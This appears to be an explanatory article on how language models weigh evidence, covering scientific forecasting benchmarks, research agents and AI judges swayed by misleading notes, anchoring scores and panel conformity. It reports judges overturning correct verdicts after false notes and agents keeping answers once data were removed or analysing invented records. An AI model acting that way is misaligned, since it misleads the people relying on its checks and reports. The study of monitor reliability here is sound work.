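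If a model really does revise its beliefs too little, the best-supported remedy is training on examples of good updating. Bayesian teaching made models keep learning after the first round, and the training that Xu and colleagues used in BeliefTrack greatly reduced failures to revise. Hiding the model's earlier answer is easier, but in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B was then too easily swayed by opposing advice.

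Training for consistency alone is a weaker remedy. *From Drift to Coherence* used training to reduce the predictable drift in models' beliefs over repeated answers, without reducing accuracy. But a model that never updates its beliefs also has no drift, so such training needs a separate check that the model still responds to new evidence.

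## Can models be trusted to weigh scientific evidence?

The Cab Problem and ProteinWorld supply the numbers a model needs, but scientists rarely have them. For example, a scientist might know that a cancer drug raises a gene's activity in skin cells and want to know whether it does the same in stomach cells. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the skin cell result is if the drug has this effect in stomach cells than if it doesn't. Nobody can look up that ratio, so the scientist has to judge whether the skin cells are relevant at all and then estimate the ratio from knowledge of the field.

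### Forecasting one experiment from others

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, by Conor Igoe and colleagues, tests this kind of judgment with a benchmark called EDB-Bio. It has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, drawn from three public collections of real data. In the first collection, each hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line. In the second, it is that a cancer cell line needs a certain gene to grow, which biologists test by disabling the gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In the third, it is that a genetic variant raises or lowers a human trait.

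Each hypothesis has a completed experiment that tests it, but the result is hidden from the model. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments and outputs the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The hypothesis counts as true only if the increase is statistically significant and above 41 per cent. The evidence is mixed, because encorafenib lowered the gene's activity by 28 per cent in a lung line and raised it by 45 per cent in a skin line. A different drug had no clear effect in the stomach line, and three more results come from unrelated drugs and cells. The hypothesis was true. The researchers deliberately included irrelevant results like the last three, aiming for about 40 per cent of each set.

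### Good rankings, poor probabilities

Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort. Both ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROC scores of 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.752 for Opus 5. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

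Their probabilities were much worse. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. Half the hypotheses were true, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288 and Opus 5 scored 0.277. Both scores are clearly worse than the constant forecast's, though the paper's abstract calls such scores "comparable" to it.

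The main problem was that hypotheses were true more often than the models' probabilities implied. The researchers call this underconfidence, though that word more often describes probabilities too close to 50 per cent.

### Did the models just start from the wrong base rate?

In the source data, only about 9 per cent of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and about 10 per cent of the gene and cell line pairs show that the cells need the gene. The researchers selected hypotheses so that half were true, but the ordinary prompt did not mention this. A model that knew the field might reasonably have started with a probability near 9 per cent.

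Suppose such a model is given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.4. A prior of 9 per cent should become 25 per cent, and a prior of 50 per cent should become 77 per cent. The model could interpret the evidence perfectly and still get a poor score.

Telling the models to start from 50 per cent improved their calibration modestly, but it made their rankings worse. The researchers also tried correcting the answers afterwards:

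corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

Here *a* makes the answers more or less extreme, and *b* moves every answer up or down, as a change of base rate would. For each field, the researchers estimated both numbers from half of the hypotheses and applied them to the other half. The table shows the Brier scores and those of the best version of Ibis0, a model the researchers trained on this task.

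| | Drugs | Gene knockouts | Genetic variants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected | 0.219 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 0.277 |
| Claude Opus 5, corrected | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.197 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0 | 0.206 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.177 |

The correction closed about three quarters of the gap between the two frontier models and Ibis0. For Opus 5, nearly all the improvement came from drugs and gene knockouts, the two fields where positive results are rare in the source data. On genetic variants, where the catalogue consists mostly of positive findings, Opus 5 already beat the constant forecast and gained little from the correction.

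This pattern suggests that the unstated base rate caused much of the poor score, but it isn't conclusive because the correction also changes how extreme the answers are. Estimating b alone would show how much of the improvement comes from the base rate.

### Are the updates the right size?

A wrong base rate shifts every belief by the same amount in log-odds, so it cancels out when you subtract one belief from the next. Igoe and colleagues could therefore check the size of the updates separately from the base rate. They revealed the evidence for 768 hypotheses one result at a time and asked the model for a new probability after each. They sorted the updates into five groups, from large decreases to large increases, and counted how many hypotheses in each group were true. They compared each group with the updates closest to zero, matching cases where the model started from a similar belief.

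slope = change in log-odds that the outcomes justified ÷ change in log-odds that the model made

Suppose a model quadruples the odds it gives some hypotheses, but their odds of being true are only twice those of similar hypotheses whose probability it hardly changed. The slope is log 2 ÷ log 4, or 0.5, so the update was twice as large as it should have been in log odds. The researchers fit one slope to all the groups. Because the slope divides by the model's own update, a value below 1 indicates overreaction, whereas an evidence coefficient below 1 indicates conservatism. This test is the log-odds version of the economists' regression of forecast errors on revisions.

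Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Ibis0. The two frontier models had slopes within this range.

Some of this overreaction may be noise. Most of the models generate text partly at random, so the stated probability can change even when the new result is worthless, which lowers the slope. But the version of Ibis0 in the table gives the same answer every time, and its slope was still only 0.41. A random jump is also as misleading as an overreaction to someone who asks only once.

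A model can overreact to each result and still give probabilities that are too low, if its starting probability is too low. Suppose a result should double the odds of a hypothesis, raising its probability from 50 to 67 per cent. A model that starts at 10 per cent and quadruples the odds has overreacted, but it reaches only 31 per cent.

Large updates also don't guarantee that a model learns much, because updates in opposite directions cancel out. Over 16 results, Opus 5 multiplied the odds of the right answer by a typical factor of only 1.4, the smallest gain of any model tested. On gene knockouts, neither frontier model clearly raised its average probability for the right answer.

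### Which results moved the models?

On average, every model raised its probability for a hypothesis after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones. Biologists with doctorates ranked the types of evidence by relevance to test whether the models also recognised it. For a drug hypothesis, they ranked evidence from the same drug in other cells highest, followed by a drug with the same mechanism, a different drug in the same cells, and a summary of the drug's effect on all genes in those cells.

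The models mostly followed the experts on gene knockouts. On drugs, they gave too little weight to evidence from drugs with the same mechanism, and all except Ibis0, especially Opus 5, gave too much weight to the summaries. On genetic variants, they gave more weight to the variant's links with other traits than to other variants in the same gene that affect the trait in question.

The experts' ranking may be partly at fault. In one example, the prompt described artesunate, a malaria drug, as having the same mechanism as belumosudil, which treats a complication of transplants. The two drugs share the broad label "inhibitor/antagonist", but the dataset lists different specific actions for them. Ibis0 questioned the match in its written reasoning and disregarded the result, which seems right. If many matches are this loose, a model should give them little weight.

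The order of the results made little difference to the frontier models. In the test that showed primacy in four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol had no clear order effect. Opus 5 gave a strong supporting result slightly less weight when it came first, a difference of less than two percentage points near the middle of the scale. The strongest primacy effect, about six points, was in the version of Ibis0 in the table.

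Another test showed models a supporting result and a copy of it with the effect reversed. If weights of evidence add, the change in log-odds after seeing both should equal the sum of the changes after seeing each alone. GPT-5.6 Sol came close, with an average discrepancy equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.06. The figure was 1.4 for Opus 5 and 5.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The test is a little unfair because two opposite reports of the same experiment suggest that something is wrong with the data, so a careful reader might discount both.

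### Training on known outcomes

Igoe and colleagues made Ibis0 by training Qwen3 with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who is 70 per cent sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for answering 70 per cent (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and 0.30 for answering 100 per cent.

One version of Ibis0 states a probability in words without reasoning first. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193 and raised its slope from 0.13 to 0.89. The slope excludes the 68 per cent of results that left this version's stated probability unchanged. Many results were irrelevant, so not changing the probability may often have been correct. A version that reasoned first did slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.207. The version in the table, which outputs a number directly instead of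 writing text, had the best Brier score and an AUROC of 0.820.

Good forecasts don't necessarily come from weighing the evidence well. On genetic variants, the best version already gave the right answer an average probability of 73 per cent before it saw any evidence, and 16 results added only five points. The researchers attribute this head start to neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit together, because a model that has learned about one of them knows a good deal about the other. On drugs, a simple statistical model that saw only the numbers, without the names of any drugs, genes or cells, scored 0.221. That is about as good as the corrected frontier models and not far behind Ibis0. (Some test results also appeared as evidence in the training data, but removing them changed Ibis0's average score by 0.005 at most.)

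The training carried over poorly to new fields. When the researchers trained the model on two fields and tested it on the third, it scored 0.254 on drugs, 0.234 on gene knockouts and 0.299 on genetic variants, beating the constant forecast only on gene knockouts. It kept 58 to 86 per cent of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining improvement in calibration may reflect little more than the model having learned that half the hypotheses are true.

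That knowledge would mislead a laboratory where most hypotheses fail. If only 9 per cent of its hypotheses are true, the laboratory should lower an answer of 77 per cent from Ibis0 to 25 per cent, using the earlier calculation in reverse.

### Choosing the next experiment

The researchers also used Ibis0 to decide which of 16 experiments to run first. For each experiment, they calculated how much the result should reduce Ibis0's uncertainty on average, as ProteinWorld's active oracle does. A second trained model generated one possible result that supported that experiment's hypothesis and one that did not. Ibis0 then estimated how likely each result was and how much it would change Ibis0's belief.

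The experiments chosen this way reduced uncertainty by an average of 0.155 bits. When models were simply asked to pick the most informative experiment, their choices reduced it by 0.062 bits at most, and random choices reduced it by 0.023. The 2.5-fold gain that the paper reports is the ratio of the first figure to the second. For a belief that starts at 50 per cent, a reduction of 0.155 bits is like moving to 73 per cent, and 0.062 bits is like moving to 65 per cent. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when simply asked to choose, so the gain depended on doing the calculation.

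The comparison favours the calculated choices because the researchers measured every gain using the beliefs of the version of Ibis0 that made those choices. That version overreacts, so some of its apparent gains may not be real. Measured instead by the probability given to the right answer, the method needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed Opus 5. For drugs, the two approaches gained about as much information as each other.

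### Forgetting the prior, ignoring the data

A research system also needs to combine new results with the model's prior beliefs. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for surprises, meaning results that move a model's belief in a hypothesis across 50 per cent. If the model discards its prior whenever it sees data, the system will count unsurprising results as surprises.

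In a small test added in February 2026, the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The share of "true" answers, used as the model's prior, was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts that supported the claim and 25 that contradicted it, the share fell to 0.51. AutoDiscovery's method, which pools the answers from before and after the evidence, gave 0.74. The researchers concluded that the model had ignored its prior and that the prior and the evidence should be combined outside the model.

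However, the 0.74 is roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.51, not the result of Bayes' rule. If the 50 facts were equally strong and independent, they would cancel out and leave the belief at 0.96, so by that standard GPT-4o's error was even larger. Averaging can also cause the opposite problem, severe conservatism. If the evidence were decisive and every later answer were "false", the combined belief would still be about 0.48. The researchers have since added a setting that lets users give the evidence more weight.

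The test is also weak evidence of base-rate neglect because it used one hypothesis and an old model. The standard prompt included an instruction to judge "based on the available evidence from prior experiments", which could have led the model to set aside its prior knowledge. As with the coin flips in *BayesBench*, the repeated answers may show the model's best guess instead of its degree of belief, so its prior may have been well below 0.96.

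Research agents often make the opposite mistake. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed or reversed the data that supported the correct answers to a set of research problems. When the data were removed, Claude agents still earned 77 per cent of the credit by giving the original answers, although they often noted that the data no longer supported them. Agents also often kept the original answer when the data were reversed. Most of those that did never mentioned a conflict with established biology, which might have been a reasonable ground for distrusting the data.

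*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports similar behaviour in the written records of agents' work. The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it in 68 per cent of the records, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent. These figures are rough, because another model labelled the steps and an agent may update a belief without writing that down. A team that reads only the final report would not notice either problem.

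### Better than the experts at AI experiments

These findings seem hard to reconcile with *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Its eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them. The 24 experts had the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one AI chip.

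efficiency = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed, for the same score

Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result.

*TasteVal* measures how soon a researcher finds a good solution. Its scores are quick and reliable, so a model that overreacts to a lucky result can discover the mistake in the next experiment and correct it. The gene-knockout screens in the EDB-Bio benchmark take about three weeks to grow, so a biologist who misreads one loses much more time.

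When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had also worked with scores, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with experts who had none. Still, a drop is what we would expect if quick feedback had made up for poor judgment of evidence.

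The transcripts also show overreaction to weak evidence. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Its efficiency was 1.68 on the seven tasks it attempted, so a model can work efficiently and still be worse than experts at judging whether a result is more than noise.

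### What should a research team check?

Before relying on a model's probabilities, a team should test the model on its own past experiments, with the results hidden. If the model is no more accurate than a forecast that always gives the team's usual success rate, the team shouldn't use its probabilities without correcting them. The formula above can correct them as long as new hypotheses succeed about as often as the old ones did. If the success rate changes, b has to change too. A team with no past results can still use the model to rank hypotheses, though a model that ranks them well in EDB-Bio may not do so in another field.

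A team should check that a model's conclusions depend on the data. A simple way is to rerun the analysis with the key results removed or reversed. If the conclusion stays the same and the model can't explain why, the team should treat the conclusion as the model's prior opinion.

A written record of beliefs makes such failures easier to find. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent records its prior, the test, the evidence and its new belief for every hypothesis. An agent that followed a plan instead of the protocol spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the hypotheses the agent accepted had started with similar priors to those it rejected, so its verdicts seem to have depended on the evidence. But the agent reached those verdicts itself, so a person still has to check whether each update was reasonable.

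When an experiment is noisy, the team should measure how much results vary between repeated runs and give the model that figure with each result. This variation is one of the few parts of a likelihood that a laboratory can measure directly.

If experiments are expensive, it is worth calculating which one would be most informative instead of just asking the model. The calculation needs a belief model that the team has already tested. An easier step is to have the model write down its prediction before each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often did this without being asked, and also wrote down when it would abandon a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the gain could be due to chance.

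## Can models be trusted to judge the work of other AI systems?

AI systems produce far more work than people can check, so developers often have another model judge it. The judge's scores can determine which answer a user sees, which model ranks higher or what behaviour training rewards. A simple judge only reads the work, but one with tools can also check it, for example by running an agent's code or querying a database that the agent was supposed to update.

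A judge model's prompt often contains an earlier opinion, such as a reviewer's comment, a label from a cheaper model or the score of a previous draft. That opinion acts as a prior, and the judge's own checks supply the evidence. If the checks settle the question, they should override the opinion.

### One false note

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can be trusted to judge the work of other AI systems. Four judges received full records of agents' work and tools for checking the results. The tasks came from five datasets, and separate checking programs supplied the correct verdicts.

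Each judge first assessed a piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the same work three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note said a domain expert had reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If it had failed the work, the note said all the requirements were met. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong.

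| | Databases | Files | Web research | Command line | Software bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 57 | 14 | 33 | 12 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 29 | 6 | 14 | 36 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 10 | 27 | 18 | 3 | 17 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches the average for Opus. Qwen's 77% is higher but comes from only 47 verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent that did the tasks in the last two datasets, so Sonnet's low rates there may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

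Some verdicts would have changed even without a note, because a judge's answers vary between runs. If a judge gets a borderline case right in 80 per cent of single runs, a majority of three will be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. But the researchers also tried a much weaker note, whose writer admitted to having "only skimmed" the work. It overturned 11 per cent of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31 per cent for the expert's note. Random variation should affect both figures about equally, so it can't explain the difference.

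### What made the note persuasive

In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 examined failed work and marked which of seven or nine types of error it contained. The researchers then added a note listing every type and measured what share of the previously unmarked types Sonnet now marked. When the note stated that the errors were present, Sonnet marked 46 to 65 per cent of them, depending on the note's grammar. When the note asked Sonnet to check for the errors, it marked only 22 to 24 per cent.

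The note led the judge to add 80 per cent of the unmarked errors when it cited a domain expert, 54 per cent when it cited an automated checker and 38 per cent when it cited another language model. Confident wording also had more effect than hedged wording, at 62 per cent for "definitely" and 22 per cent for "possibly". A sensible reader would also give more weight to experts and to confident claims, but the judge added too many errors that it had missed on its own.

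Notes alleging failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes alleging success. On the database tasks, notes alleging failure overturned 61 per cent of correct passes, while notes alleging success overturned 34 per cent of correct failures. The pattern was the same on three other datasets but reversed for software bugs, where notes alleging failure overturned 21 per cent and notes alleging success overturned 36 per cent. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges were harder to persuade to fail the bug fixes because the agents' own tests had passed.

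Part of the asymmetry may be reasonable. A judge can refute a claim that the work is complete by finding one broken requirement. A claim that something is missing is harder to refute, because the expert may have noticed a problem the judge did not check for.

### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

The researchers had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare the judge's work with and without the note and sort the harmful changes into three types:

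- **Over-trust:** the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invented a fact or a requirement that supported the note.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

Over-trust accounted for 67 per cent of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75 per cent of Opus's (the paper gives the version as both 4.7 and 4.6). The other two judges' failures were more evenly spread. Three people classified 97 harmful changes on the pass-or-fail question without seeing the models' labels. They attributed 73 per cent to over-trust, 18 per cent to under-investigation and 9 per cent to hallucination. The models had attributed nearly three times as many of these cases to hallucination as the people did.

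In one case of over-trust, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the expert's note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made the same checks and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work with a confidence of 0.70.

Under-investigation is a different kind of failure. In one case, an agent that was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees had analysed 12 invented ones. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and rated the work 25 per cent complete. When told in a note that the work was complete, the judge never counted the records and rated the work 95 per cent complete.

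### Is it reasonable to defer to an expert?

Deferring to an adviser who disagrees with you is correct when the adviser is more likely to be right, as in the earlier experiments on advice. The judges had some reason to defer, since they were right only 71 to 76 per cent of the time without notes.

In the case of the customer records, the right verdict depends heavily on the judge's starting confidence. Suppose the expert is right 95 per cent of the time, so that an allegation of failure is 19 times as likely if the work failed as if it succeeded. After such an allegation, a judge that was 99 per cent sure of success should drop to 84 per cent and still pass the work, while one that was 75 per cent sure should drop to 14 per cent and defer.

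The judge's confidence that the agent had succeeded fell from 99 per cent to 30 per cent. To justify that drop, the note would have to be 231 times as likely after a failure as after a success. The initial 99 per cent may well have been too high, but the judge had just made the checks that settled the question, and the note named no requirement that the agent had missed. An average accuracy of 75 per cent is a poor guide to a case with such clear evidence.

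The defence works better when the evidence is ambiguous. It also works better for the judge than for the people who rely on the judge, because someone who asks for a second opinion and gets a repeat of the first will count the same evidence twice.

The judges had no way to determine how unreliable the notes were. Each note contradicted the judge's majority verdict, so it was right only when that verdict was wrong, about a quarter of the time.

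### Earlier scores

Many automated systems score a draft, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and then score the revision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one. Eight models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 needed for acceptance. One version of the prompt gave no history, another said that the text was a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked the earlier scores at random from below 4 and never changed the texts, so these scores contained no information about quality.

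Across 185,271 valid ratings, the history with a score clearly lowered the average rating for seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, which cut its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings did not clearly change.

The researchers also reported Cohen's *d*, which divides the change in the average rating by the typical spread of the ratings. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest value, 0.71, because its ratings varied little, though its average fell by only 0.25 points. Claude's value was 0.44.

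Anchoring normally pulls an estimate toward a particular number, but here the size of the earlier score sometimes hardly mattered. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 with no history of earlier attempts and about 4.36 with one, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary task, though, its rating rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. Being told that an earlier attempt had fallen short may therefore have lowered the ratings as much as the number did.

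The same researchers also used real marketing messages that people had labelled for compliance with the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of these errors when it could not see the classifier's label, but only 11.3 per cent when it could. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, it switched to that label in 10 per cent of the cases it had otherwise got right.

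### Warning the judge or hiding the verdict

Warning models to disregard earlier evaluations had mixed results. On the marketing messages, the warning prevented wrong labels from lowering overall accuracy and used few extra tokens. On the one text-rating task where Kapetanovic and colleagues tested it, GPT-4.1's ratings fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Requiring step-by-step analysis increased the fall to 0.63 points and used 18 per cent more tokens.

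Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. One was a line in the instructions saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable. Another required the judge to cite evidence for each requirement. A third added a page of advice that the researchers had drawn from the judge's past runs. The last used a second check to overturn any failing verdict that did not cite a specific fault.

The first two columns of the table show the results. The last two columns apply these results to a judge that would get 75 of 100 cases right without notes. One of these columns assumes that every note contradicts the judge, as in the experiment. The other assumes that the notes come from a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, makes errors unrelated to the judge's, and affects the judge only when the two disagree.

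| | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) | Right out of 100, contradictory notes | Right out of 100, good reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18 | 30 | 69 | 80 |
| Warning line | 5 | 12 | 74 | 77 |
| Cite evidence | 16 | 19 | 68 | 78 |
| Page of advice | 8 | 13 | 72 | 77 |
| Second check | 16 | 29 | 70 | 80 |

The warning line works best of the four against unreliable notes, but it leads to about three fewer correct verdicts in 100 when the reviewer is good. Some of the lost corrections are more valuable than others. Across the four judges, about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In one example, a web page was blocked, and only the judge that had seen the note looked for an archived copy, which showed that the agent's claim was false. In another 29 per cent, the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right.

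If the note is hidden, the judge's accuracy stays at 75 per cent however good or bad the reviewer is. A supervisor can still use the reviewer's opinion by comparing it with the judge's verdict afterwards. If the judge and the good reviewer make unrelated errors, they will agree in 70 cases out of 100 and be right in 96 per cent of those. A person can then examine the other 30. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that the verdict was right if the judge had seen the reviewer's opinion first.

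### Collecting judgments separately

The same reasoning applies to panels of models. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs with complete results, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent after one round, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. In a slightly larger sample, 96 per cent of changed verdicts moved toward the majority the model had seen.

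At first, the panel was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, and the judges agreed unanimously on all of them. By then, a supervisor who checked only the programs the judges disagreed on would have missed every error.

Discussion among model judges can raise or lower their accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges read debates in which two AI systems defended opposite answers. They gave some model judges true background beliefs and others false ones, so accuracy started near 50 per cent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 then had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. When seven judges based on a mix of models discussed the answer without having to agree, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 per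 cent. With human judges, the accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it, and group discussion did not improve it further.

Judges that never see one another's answers can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

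effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, although nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all be wrong. Collecting judgments separately therefore preserves any disagreement among the judges but doesn't make them independent. A human reviewer or a program that runs the code may add more information than a tenth model.

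### Recording beliefs and changing the order

A judge's final verdict may not show how its beliefs changed along the way. Carro and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs before a debate, after it and after a discussion among the judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges with false background beliefs were right 11 per cent of the time at first, 4 per cent after the debate and 15 per cent after a discussion that did not require consensus. Judges with true beliefs were right 91, 97 and 85 per cent of the time at the same three points. Average accuracy hardly changed, so the final figure alone would not have shown that the judges became more entrenched during the debate and then conformed during the discussion.

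A record made after each check would also expose over-trust, because the verdict would contradict the judge's own findings. Nobody in these studies tested whether keeping such a record makes judges more accurate. Asking repeatedly can also change the verdicts. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them any other opinions, unanimity still rose about 80 per cent as much as it did with the full exchange. A supervisor should therefore keep the first answer as well as the latest one.

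In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) suggest having the judge rate an answer before and after it sees other opinions, and reporting any change in the rating. Clinical researchers similarly hide each patient's treatment from the people who assess the results. Guerra and colleagues compared separate ratings made with and without other opinions. When the opinions were all correct, seeing them tended to raise Mistral 7B's ratings of the same answers but lower those of GPT-4o and three other judges. Averaging over several judges could hide such shifts, so researchers should report them separately for each judge.

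Changing the order of the evidence is a simpler precaution. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. They used this as a control and did not measure how much it improved accuracy. Like averaging over orders in the earlier tests, it can't remove an error that the judge makes in both orders.

### Testing the judge on known cases

Guerra and colleagues also had four small open models rate answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the gap grew from 1.59 points to 3.30. Without such a test, a team might mistake consistent scores for accurate ones.

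Some developers try to keep a judge independent by having it solve the task before it sees the work. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this on four small programming tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. On one task, solving it first reduced the number of faulty programs that got high scores from at least 90 out of 96 to none in both runs. On another, where the judge's solution was wrong, the number rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other.

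A supervisor can check for this problem in advance by having the judge attempt tasks with known answers. Gozel paid about 15 pence for 12 such attempts. The judge failed the second task all three times. It solved the first only once in three attempts, so the method's perfect result there may have been partly luck.

Test cases with known answers should also include misleading notes, because a judge's accuracy without notes does not show how easily it is swayed. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of Brown and colleagues' four judges without notes, at 76 per cent. If it had been given a false note on every case it judged correctly and no note on the others, its accuracy would have fallen to 47 per cent, the lowest of the four. Sonnet 4.6's would have fallen only from 75 to 67 per cent. Some of the notes should be true, because a judge that ignored every note would get a perfect score on a test with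 only false ones.
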